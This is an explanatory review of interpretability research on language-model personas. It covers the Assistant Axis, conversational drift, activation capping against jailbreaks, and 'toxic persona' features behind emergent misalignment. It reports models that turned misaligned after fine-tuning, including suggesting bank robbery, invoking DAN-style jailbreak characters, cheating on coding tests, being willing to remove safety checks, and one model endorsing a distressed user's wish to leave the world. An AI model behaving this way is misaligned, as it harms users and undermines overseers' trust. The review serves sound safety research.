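Some version of the axis should exist in base models if Marks and colleagues are right about where the assistant comes from. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on role-played answers generated by the instruct version, and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. The base model therefore distinguishes between characters in much the same way when it processes this text. But the instruct model generated the text, so the result doesn't show which characters the base model would produce by itself.

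Steering gives more direct evidence. The team added the axes from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base versions as these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

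Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. This fits the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that vectors for single traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

### Drift during conversations

An assistant can also leave its usual place without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They used three different models for this role in case one of them behaved unusually.

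In coding conversations, the models stayed close to their default position, and in writing help only Gemma moved much. All three models moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Llama moved furthest in the philosophical discussions. The messages that preceded the lowest projections included emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own nature. Checklists, technical questions and requests for edits kept the models near their default position.

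A model's position on the axis depends heavily on what the user has just written, which is somewhat different from the slow slide that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The user's messages also depend on the conversation so far. The movement is reversible. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of an insider-trading broker and complied with harmful requests. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant's range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half of the time.

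Leaving the assistant's range makes a model more likely to give harmful answers but doesn't determine whether it will. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in the first turn, then made a harmful request in the second. The first turn's projection onto the assistant axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers, with a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often. The axis thus measures distance from the assistant and indicates little about whether a distant character is malicious.

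The stability of coding conversations may not extend beyond short chats. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long, multi-step coding sessions, found changes in the assistant's manner across 23 models from ten organisations. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. These results concern behaviour and may not reflect movement along the Assistant Axis.

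### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant could damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that intervenes only when the projection is unusually low. They call it activation capping, although it sets a minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

h is the activation, v is the unit vector along the Assistant Axis, h · v is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

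For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 3. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so the minimum is 2 − 3 = −1. The formula therefore adds one unit of v, which gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. The activation (5, 5) doesn't change because its projection, 7, is already above τ.

The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 recorded answers, which is close to the default assistant's average. A quarter of those answers fall below τ, so the cap affects more than rare extremes. It has to act on several neighbouring layers at once to have a useful effect.

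With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models for which the team reports results. (Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%.) Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so a model that had complied with 70% of the jailbreaks would still comply with about 28%. The team chose the settings using these same evaluations, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new ones.

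Replaying some of the troubling conversations with capping gave encouraging results. In one, Llama had come to present itself as the user's companion and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, the model recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. These cases illustrate the effect of capping but don't measure it, and in each, a person or another language model played the user.

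A cap that suits English can be wrong for other languages. Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate axis from Qwen3-32B in each of 30 other languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise doesn't explain the low Swahili similarity, since two independent Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. Machine translation may explain part of it, because no native speakers checked the prompts.

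In all 30 languages, the default assistant's average projection fell below the minimum calibrated on English. Capping would therefore alter ordinary, harmless answers in those languages. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, but were weaker in Llama.

### What role-played characters keep

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that much of the assistant remains active when Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small instruct model, plays a character, even though the Assistant Axis places role-played characters and the assistant at opposite ends. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. These directions are called features, and many have a readable meaning.

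The team compared three settings. In the first, the model answered emotional messages as the default assistant. In the second, it answered as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories about characters who felt the same emotions. The team started with tens of thousands of features at three layers and kept a few hundred that were frequently active, differed between settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering.

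Six of these features gave other characters the habits of an assistant, such as offering help or asking whether the user has any questions. On average, they were active in 81.8% of the assistant's answers and 56.6% of the role-played ones, but in at most 2.2% of the stories. Features for the model's identity as an AI showed a similar pattern, except that one at the earliest layer was also active in stories. None of the random control directions had comparable effects.

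Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played characters keep an assistant core and add to it, while story characters lack the core. This is compatible with the Assistant Axis because the axis is a difference between averages, so anything the assistant and the role-played characters share cancels out.

Part of the result may reflect supportive conversation in general. The janitor and the dog were replying to an upset user, while a story has no user to comfort. This could explain why a feature for validating someone's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the assistant and all four characters. It explains identity features less well. One that represents Gemma as Google's language model was active in 11% to 68% of answers, depending on the character, although none of the four was a language model. All four were also rather amiable, so the experiment doesn't show whether a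 villain would keep as much of the core.

The team repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. Features for assistant habits and AI identity were active in 74.2% of the assistant's answers, 56.4% of the role-played answers and at most 0.1% of the stories. The pattern therefore isn't specific to Gemma or to one set of autoencoders, but both models are small.

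Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish immersed performance from the assistant's usual detachment. One was active in all of Gemma's stories and nearly all of its answers as the janitor, robot and dog, but in only 4.3% of its default answers. Those default answers were mostly replies to users who expressed strong emotions, especially stress and anger, and the assistant sometimes added stage directions or spoke theatrically. Suppressing the feature restored the assistant's usual manner.

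This may be part of what happens when a model drifts along the Assistant Axis. In ten-turn conversations that began with emotional messages, the feature was strongly active in Gemma from the first reply. Its counterpart in Llama started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. The comparison used only 12 emotional and 12 neutral openings. Llama kept repeating safety refusals in three of its emotional conversations, so an active feature does not always lead to theatrical behaviour.

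## Layer depth and number of dimensions in small and large models

Lu and colleagues mapped characters at the middle layer of each model but capped activations at layers closer to the output. The layer where a persona is easiest to read may differ from the layer where steering works best, and the persona may span more than one direction at either layer. The best layer for reading, the best layer for steering, and the number of directions could each change independently with model size.

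Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so relative depths from different papers can be off by one layer.

### Where a persona can be read

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) gave three instruct models statements that either fitted a persona or did not. The 14 personas included political views, ethical theories and the Big Five personality traits. All three models have 32 layers and 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, the study took the activation at each statement's last token and measured how far apart the two groups were. The distances were largest in layers 20 to 31, roughly the final third, and Llama 3 8B separated the groups most clearly in its last layer.

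Some separation was present in much earlier layers. The team's silhouette score is near 0 when two groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are compact and far apart. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.50 at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 31. The early score probably reflects differences in wording, since the model has done very little processing by layer 1. The distance between the groups rose far more, from 0.4 to 27.6, but distances also increase when activation vectors get longer, which does not affect the silhouette score.

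Other researchers locate personas nearer the middle layers. In *DPN-LE* (2026), activations for opposite ends of the Big Five traits begin to separate at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and separate more clearly in later layers. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) finds most of the neurons that respond differently to contrasting personality prompts in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the direction of persona vectors changes gradually from layer to layer at first, then sharply at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, and stays stable through the final layer.

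These findings are compatible, because a persona can become readable in the middle of a model and still be easiest to read near the end. Poonia and Jain (2025) suggest in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* that this happens because early feed-forward layers turn the words that name a persona into a richer representation, which attention blocks in the middle layers then use to shape the answer. In the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, Danilov and colleagues found that the share of features for specific subjects, such as animals or teaching, rose with depth, from 2% of the features they kept at layer 9 to 11% at layer 17 and 21% at layer 22.

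All of these models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) comes closest to a comparison by size, with a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. They used uncontroversial statements for training and gave the models no persona. They then told each model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to controversial statements.

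If a persona has affected how the model represents a statement, the probe's reading should differ between personas. In all eight models, this difference was close to zero in the early layers and emerged at roughly 40% to 50% of the model's depth, so the relative depth was not obviously different in the larger models. But the team compared only seven depths per model, so they could have missed a shift of less than about an eighth of the model's depth.

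They also report the layer at which the probes classified ordinary statements most accurately:

| Family | Smaller model: best layer | Larger model: best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 17 of 32 (53%) | 70B: 41 of 80 (51%) |
| Ministral 3 | 8B: 27 of 34 (79%) | 14B: 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 33 of 36 (92%) | 32B: 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 31 of 34 (91%) | 27B: 48 of 62 (77%) |

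The best layer's relative depth is greater in the larger Ministral model, smaller in the larger Gemma model, and almost unchanged in the other two families. It depends more on family than on size. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but their best layers differ by only two percentage points in relative depth. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are about the same size, but their best layers differ by 39 points. These layers are approximate, since probes at neighbouring layers did about as well, and they show where a model represents truth and morality rather than personas.

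### Where steering works

Steering also requires enough remaining layers for the change to affect the model's output. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of Gemma-3-4B, which has only five layers after it, because steering there had little effect in preliminary tests. The last layers, where Cintas and colleagues could distinguish personas most clearly, may therefore be poorly suited to steering.

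*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports steering tests at every layer of four models. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 in Mistral, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5, which has only 28 layers. The best layer also varied slightly by behaviour. In Llama 2, it was layer 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours. Qwen2.5's relatively late response fits the sharp change in its persona vectors at layer 20, compared with layer 14 in the similarly sized Llama model.

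The table sets these results beside the layers that other researchers have used.

| Model | Intervention | Layers | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adding a vector at the best layer | 12–16 of 32 | 38–50% | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
| Qwen2.5 | Adding a vector at the best layer | 17–19 of 28 | 61–68% | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adding a vector at a chosen layer | 20 of 28 | 71% | *Persona Vectors in Games* |
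| OLMo-3-7B | Adding a vector at a chosen layer | 16 or 20 of 32 | 50% or 63% | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | Capping several layers | 46–53 of 64 | 72–83% | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Capping several layers | 56–71 of 80 | 70–89% | Lu and colleagues |

The two largest models in this table are steered at later layers, but this may be because of the method rather than their size. They are the only models with capping, which acts on several layers at once. Lu and colleagues tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, centred at various depths. They chose the block with the best trade-off between fewer harmful answers and good benchmark scores, which is not necessarily where the axis has the strongest effect. When they instead added the Assistant Axis to the same models' activations at a middle layer, this also changed the models' behaviour.

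The two capped blocks are centred at almost the same relative depth, 77% in Qwen3 32B and 79% in Llama 3.3 70B. This is mild evidence against a large effect of size, although the models come from different families. The OLMo layers add little evidence because Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose them based on earlier findings instead of testing every layer. A proper comparison would steer the same persona traits at every layer in several sizes of one family, but there appears to be no such study.

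The layer where a probe works best isn't always a good layer for steering. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for a model's preferences in Gemma-3-27B and in Qwen-3.5-122B, which has 122 billion total parameters. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.946 with held-out preferences in Qwen, compared with 0.874 in Gemma, but steering along the probe's direction had about 15 times less effect in Qwen. Trying six layers between 25% and 90% of Qwen's depth didn't help, and neither did varying the steering strength 40-fold at the probe's best layer. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of options, so it doesn't show how often steering fails where a probe predicts well.

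### Counting the dimensions of persona space

The principal component analysis by Lu and colleagues is the most direct evidence on the number of dimensions. They counted how many components account for 70% of the variance between role vectors, then did the same with vectors for 240 traits.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of role variance | Trait vectors | Components for 70% of trait variance |
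|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 239 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 463 | 8 | 240 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 240 | 7 |

The role counts increase with model size, but three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The count also doubles between Gemma and Qwen, which are similar in size, so something other than size probably has a large influence. The trait counts are much closer together. Llama needs almost five times as many components as Gemma for roles, but less than twice as many for traits.

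A count of this kind depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model, such as the threshold. In the earlier example with four roles, the first of two components accounted for 80% of the variance, so that space has one dimension at a threshold of 70% and two at 90%.

The number of dimensions also depends on the set of roles. PCA subtracts the average, so n vectors can vary along at most n − 1 directions, and a short list of roles limits the count. Within that limit, the mix of roles determines how the variance is distributed. Adding twenty kinds of pirate would add variance mostly along the directions that already distinguish pirates, and could lower the count. Adding characters unlike any of the others would tend to raise it.

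Filtering then removes roles that a model rarely plays, so it changes the list differently for each model. Llama ended up with the fewest vectors and the most components, so the number of vectors can't by itself explain its high number of components. Noise might contribute, because random errors point in many directions and can make a space appear to have more dimensions than it does. A role vector may be the average of ten to 1,200 answers. If the answers vary independently, the random error in an average of ten has 120 times the variance of the error in an average of 1,200.

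Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by using the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components. If two components have variances of 100 and 25, as in the four-role example, the ratio is 125²/(100² + 25²), or about 1.5. If both had the same variance, the ratio would be 2.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies this measure to 1,000 personas at each of the 94 layers of a Qwen3 model. The ratio was on average 0.52 percentage points lower in the version fine-tuned on insecure code than in the version fine-tuned on secure code, and it fell most clearly in the final layers. The number of dimensions can therefore change with fine-tuning and depth, but Lu and colleagues published counts only for the middle layer.

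They also measured how much of a model's ordinary activity takes place in persona space. In 18,777 assistant answers to prompts from a public collection of chats, the components of persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the overall variance in activations. They give only this range for the three models, so we can't tell whether the share varies with model size. The rest of the variance probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers. The share is much lower than 70% because it is measured against the variation between individual answers on many subjects, while the 70% refers to the variation between averages for different characters.

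No one appears to have run the comparison needed to tell whether persona space gains dimensions with model size. Researchers would have to give several models from one family the same roles, keep the same number of answers for each role, and apply the same threshold at the same relative depth.

### Why one working direction can be part of several

A trait can have more than one dimension even if a single persona vector steers it well. Suppose a model has two numbers per token and jokes whenever either of them exceeds 5. Starting from (1, 1), adding (5, 0) makes it joke, and so does adding (0, 5), although the two vectors are perpendicular. A researcher who found the first vector could steer the model's humour reliably, and would discover the second only if the model kept joking after they suppressed the first.

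The best-studied case is the refusal of harmful requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters have cones of directions that control refusal, where earlier work had concluded that there was only one direction. A cone consists of all the combinations of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights, and every direction in it affects refusal. The paper also found that perpendicular directions need not be independent, since intervening on one can change how the model responds along another.

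Persona traits may well be similar. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B, and all three steered the model even though they pointed in quite different directions.

Kozlowski and colleagues studied political personas, and their results give another reason to doubt that a single vector captures a whole persona. They built axes such as good–bad by subtracting the activations for words like "bad" from those for words like "good". In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, the liberal–conservative axis was almost perpendicular to the good–bad axis. The cosine similarity between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 with the liberal persona and −0.47 with the conservative persona.

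A persona that added the same vector p to every activation could not have this effect, because p would cancel in the subtraction: (g + p) − (b + p) = g − b. So the persona must change the activations for different words in different ways at the layer where the team measured the axes. A single vector added at an earlier layer could still be the cause, because the layers in between transform different activations differently.

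For each of the eight models, the team calculated how the similarities between 33 axes differed between the two personas. At about 75% of the models' depth, these differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. This suggests that models of 4 to 70 billion parameters reorganise their concepts in much the same way when they adopt these personas, but the correlation doesn't measure how many dimensions each model uses to do so.

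The only evidence from a single model family on how the number of dimensions changes with size concerns refusal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that a single direction accounted for most refusal behaviour in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but not in those with 8 and 14 billion. Size may not be the reason, because one direction was also enough in Qwen2.5 7B, which is nearly as large as the 8B model but, unlike it, was not trained in step-by-step reasoning. Winninger considers measurement the study's main weakness, since the language models that judged the answers can give different scores when their instructions change. It is still unknown whether evil, sycophancy or the Assistant persona also spreads over more directions in larger models.

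## Misaligned persona features found inside fine-tuned models

Betley and colleagues suggested that the same internal features might drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, but they didn't look for such features inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, without choosing any traits in advance. They decomposed GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, fine-tuned the model on bad advice, and checked which features had become more active.

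### Sparse autoencoders and model diffing

The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which Danilov and colleagues also used to study role-play. It approximates each token's activation as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant vector, and the d's are the feature directions, which are the same for every token. Each a is the activity of one feature on this token. Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as close to h as possible while keeping most of the a's at zero. In the autoencoder for GPT-4o, n is 2.1 million, but at most 64 features can be active on any one token.

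This limit makes the features meaningful. If we ignore b, the activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which uses two features, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses one. If malicious text often produces activations along (0.6, 0.8), an autoencoder that can use only a few features per token will tend to learn that direction, even though nobody has labelled any text as malicious. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

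The team trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they expected the important features to form in pretraining. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models.

GPT-4o wrote the fine-tuning data, which consisted of 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna, and the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

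The comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, called model diffing, had four steps:

1. Run both versions on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and calculate the average activity of each feature.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For the 40 that cause the most misalignment, find the strongest push that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent.
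4. Keep the ten features that control misalignment most strongly, and interpret them.

The steering step is necessary because a feature can become more active as a mere side effect of fine-tuning. Each feature's number is its rank in the second step. The feature with the strongest effect was #10, so nine others had larger increases in activation but affected misalignment less.

### The "toxic persona" feature

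In pretraining text, feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives several examples, including German airmen in the Second World War laughing about firing on a crowd, and a fictional schemer who plans to trick Harry Potter into marriage. In chats, the feature activates on jailbreaks, especially persona-based ones. A randomly chosen jailbreak of this kind activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt about 96% of the time.

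Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, for example, it proposed one based on power over others. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models made them less misaligned. It almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice. Adding enough of the direction to cause misalignment sometimes also made answers incoherent or cut them off.

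Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews, and the last three relate to fiction and first-person narration. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong answers tended to activate features for sarcasm, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers activated one for understatement. The misaligned persona is therefore several related characters, which training data can mix in different proportions.

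Wang and colleagues found a direct reason why fine-tuning on incorrect advice, such as bad car maintenance tips, can activate a toxic persona. The fine-tuning loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the training answers. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, without changing any weights, reduced the loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and increased it on almost all the correct ones. Training on incorrect advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like this persona, which also brings out the persona's other behaviors.

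*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that doesn't need such an incentive. Because features overlap, strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding one unit of the first raises the projection on the second by 0.6. In models from three families with 2 to 27 billion parameters, features from data that caused misalignment were closer to harmful features than features from other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. Both mechanisms could operate at once, and others could help explain the misalignment that remained.

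The change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the advice and code datasets. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because the team had ranked the features using nine of these misaligned models. Mixtures of good and bad data gave a stronger result. The feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the measured rate of misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

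The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The feature was not very active in GPT-4o models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though these models sometimes gave incoherent answers that the judge scored as misaligned.

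### Reasoning models and repair

Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, using an automatic judge to reward insecure code or inaccurate advice. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than 6,000 written examples. The training still produced broad misalignment, which suggests that the model already contained a persona suited to the rewarded behavior.

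Some fine-tuned models named a persona in their reasoning. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training on insecure code, a version without safety training reasoned that it should answer as a "bad boy persona", then gave a crude answer about men and women. Other misaligned models mentioned "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), characters from well-known jailbreaks. Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. This evidence doesn't depend on an autoencoder, but what a model writes about its role may not reflect what causes its behaviour.

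Repairing a misaligned model takes little data. Further training on secure code lowered the misalignment rate of the insecure-code version of GPT-4o to 0.1% (one ambiguous answer) after about 120 examples. The paper's overview gives 200 as the number needed for full suppression. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5%.

The repair may be less thorough than these rates suggest. Repairing the model with health advice made the toxic persona feature less active, but the feature stayed above its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

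### Helpful-assistant features

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour then took the 1,000 features whose activity decreased most after training on bad advice and added each back to the misaligned models. Seven of the ten that best restored aligned behaviour concern answering questions, explaining things or giving advice. The other three represent sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal and financial jargon.

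The feature whose activity had fallen the most was the most effective at restoring alignment. Dupré la Tour numbers it #−1 and calls it the "assistant persona" feature. On web pages, it is active on instructions and consumer advice written in a tone like ChatGPT's. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active of all the features. Restoring its activity brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other features that restored alignment made the models less coherent.

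Subtracting many of the best of these features from the original GPT-4o had little effect, which suggests that misalignment is not simply the absence of the assistant. Adding the toxic persona feature causes misalignment, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. Dupré la Tour concludes that some features drive misalignment while others protect against it.

The asymmetry may arise because removing the assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. When #−1 was subtracted, GPT-4o gave answers that a language model described as creative, abstract and whimsical, which is far from malicious. Lu and colleagues found something similar on the Assistant Axis, where the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on bad advice makes GPT-4o malicious because it both weakens the assistant and strengthens a villain. Dupré la Tour speculates that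 models adopt any new persona this way, but he tested only misaligned ones.

### The same search in small open models

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's activations. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) ran a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on the instruct models, using web text, chats and a small amount of harmful training data.

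They measured the change in activations at a single position, just before the assistant's reply, and selected the 200 features whose directions were most similar to that change. They then tested the effects of steering with 32 two-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. The features with the largest effects were around layers 7 to 11 of 32 in Llama and 11 to 15 of 28 in Qwen. Finally, they picked ten relevant features in each model by hand.

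Many of the features found in Llama and Qwen resemble those found in GPT-4o. One Llama feature is active on versions of the "DAN" jailbreak that ask for an evil character, and steering with it made the model plan a nuclear meltdown. Other Llama features represent psychological manipulation, scams and the "AntiGPT" jailbreak. Qwen has features for sarcasm, fictional villains and sadism. Removing the ten features at one layer substantially reduced misaligned answers in both models but did not eliminate them.

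The features were fairly stable across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. Of the top 200 features, 145 in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared every time, including all ten hand-picked features in Llama but only five of the ten in Qwen. However, fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of the features, though less than bad advice did. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that post-training strongly suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens that suppression.

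In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether such features are needed for misalignment to develop. They found 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. Training on bad financial advice had made some of them more active and others less active. They then repeated the fine-tuning, adding a penalty that grew with the square of how far each feature moved past its original level in the harmful direction.

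With the same 20 features, this method reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six training subjects. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, and incoherent answers rose by less than three percentage points. Penalising random features had little or no effect. The full procedure also worked in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using autoencoders and features specific to each model.

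Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data). In the affected Llama model, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features at the same layer that could steer misalignment, and blocking these as well kept the misalignment rate lower. Training therefore produces misalignment through the original 20 features first, but can also produce it through others.

### Four models from 7 to 27 billion parameters

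The widest comparison so far is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), which covers four instruct models. The team trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and another on good answers to the same kind of question, then compared the two copies. This cancels out changes that any medical training would cause, which addresses the problem that Arditi and Chen noticed with good advice.

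Training on harmful answers strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. The team selected 25 to 39 candidate features per model and steered the well-behaved copies with each one. For steering, the table shows the highest misalignment rates reached with at most 10% of answers incoherent. For fine-tuning, it shows the highest rates for any of the three subjects.

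| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 35% |

The steering rates increase with model size, but size is probably not the main reason. The three smaller models are almost the same size, yet their rates range from 16% to 35%. The autoencoders for the Gemma models also come from a different developer than those for the other two models. Gemma 3 27B's 62% rate comes from one feature, which is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant and resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. No other feature in that model exceeded 13%, so its typical feature was no more powerful than those in the smaller models.

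Steering with features chosen at random from the same rankings almost never caused misalignment. Averaged over features, the highest misalignment rates were 0.2% or less in the three smaller models, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features. As in GPT-4o, the features that had changed most were not the ones that steered best.

Restoring weakened features reduced misalignment in these models too. In the medical version of Llama, a feature that activates on claims about the assistant's role reduced it from 23% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3%. However, steering did not make the models more coherent, so none of these features clearly matches the effect of #−1 in GPT-4o.

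### Tracing the features to web text

If the features exist before fine-tuning, they must come from earlier training. The developers of these four models don't publish their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web documents from the training mix for the open OLMo 3 models as a substitute. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity.

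The top documents included fan-site descriptions of villains and accounts of coercive control. Sarcasm features activated on mocking text about many subjects, often in political blogs. The ranking shows which texts activate a feature now, but it is weaker evidence of which texts created the feature.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the top documents. This strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not produce coherent misalignment. Even after a language model cleaned up the documents and added a matching question to each, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a case where 32% of answers were incoherent.

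Results were different when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 11%, with few incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, they produced a rate of 4%, compared with 10% for pairs based on the selected documents at the same learning rate.

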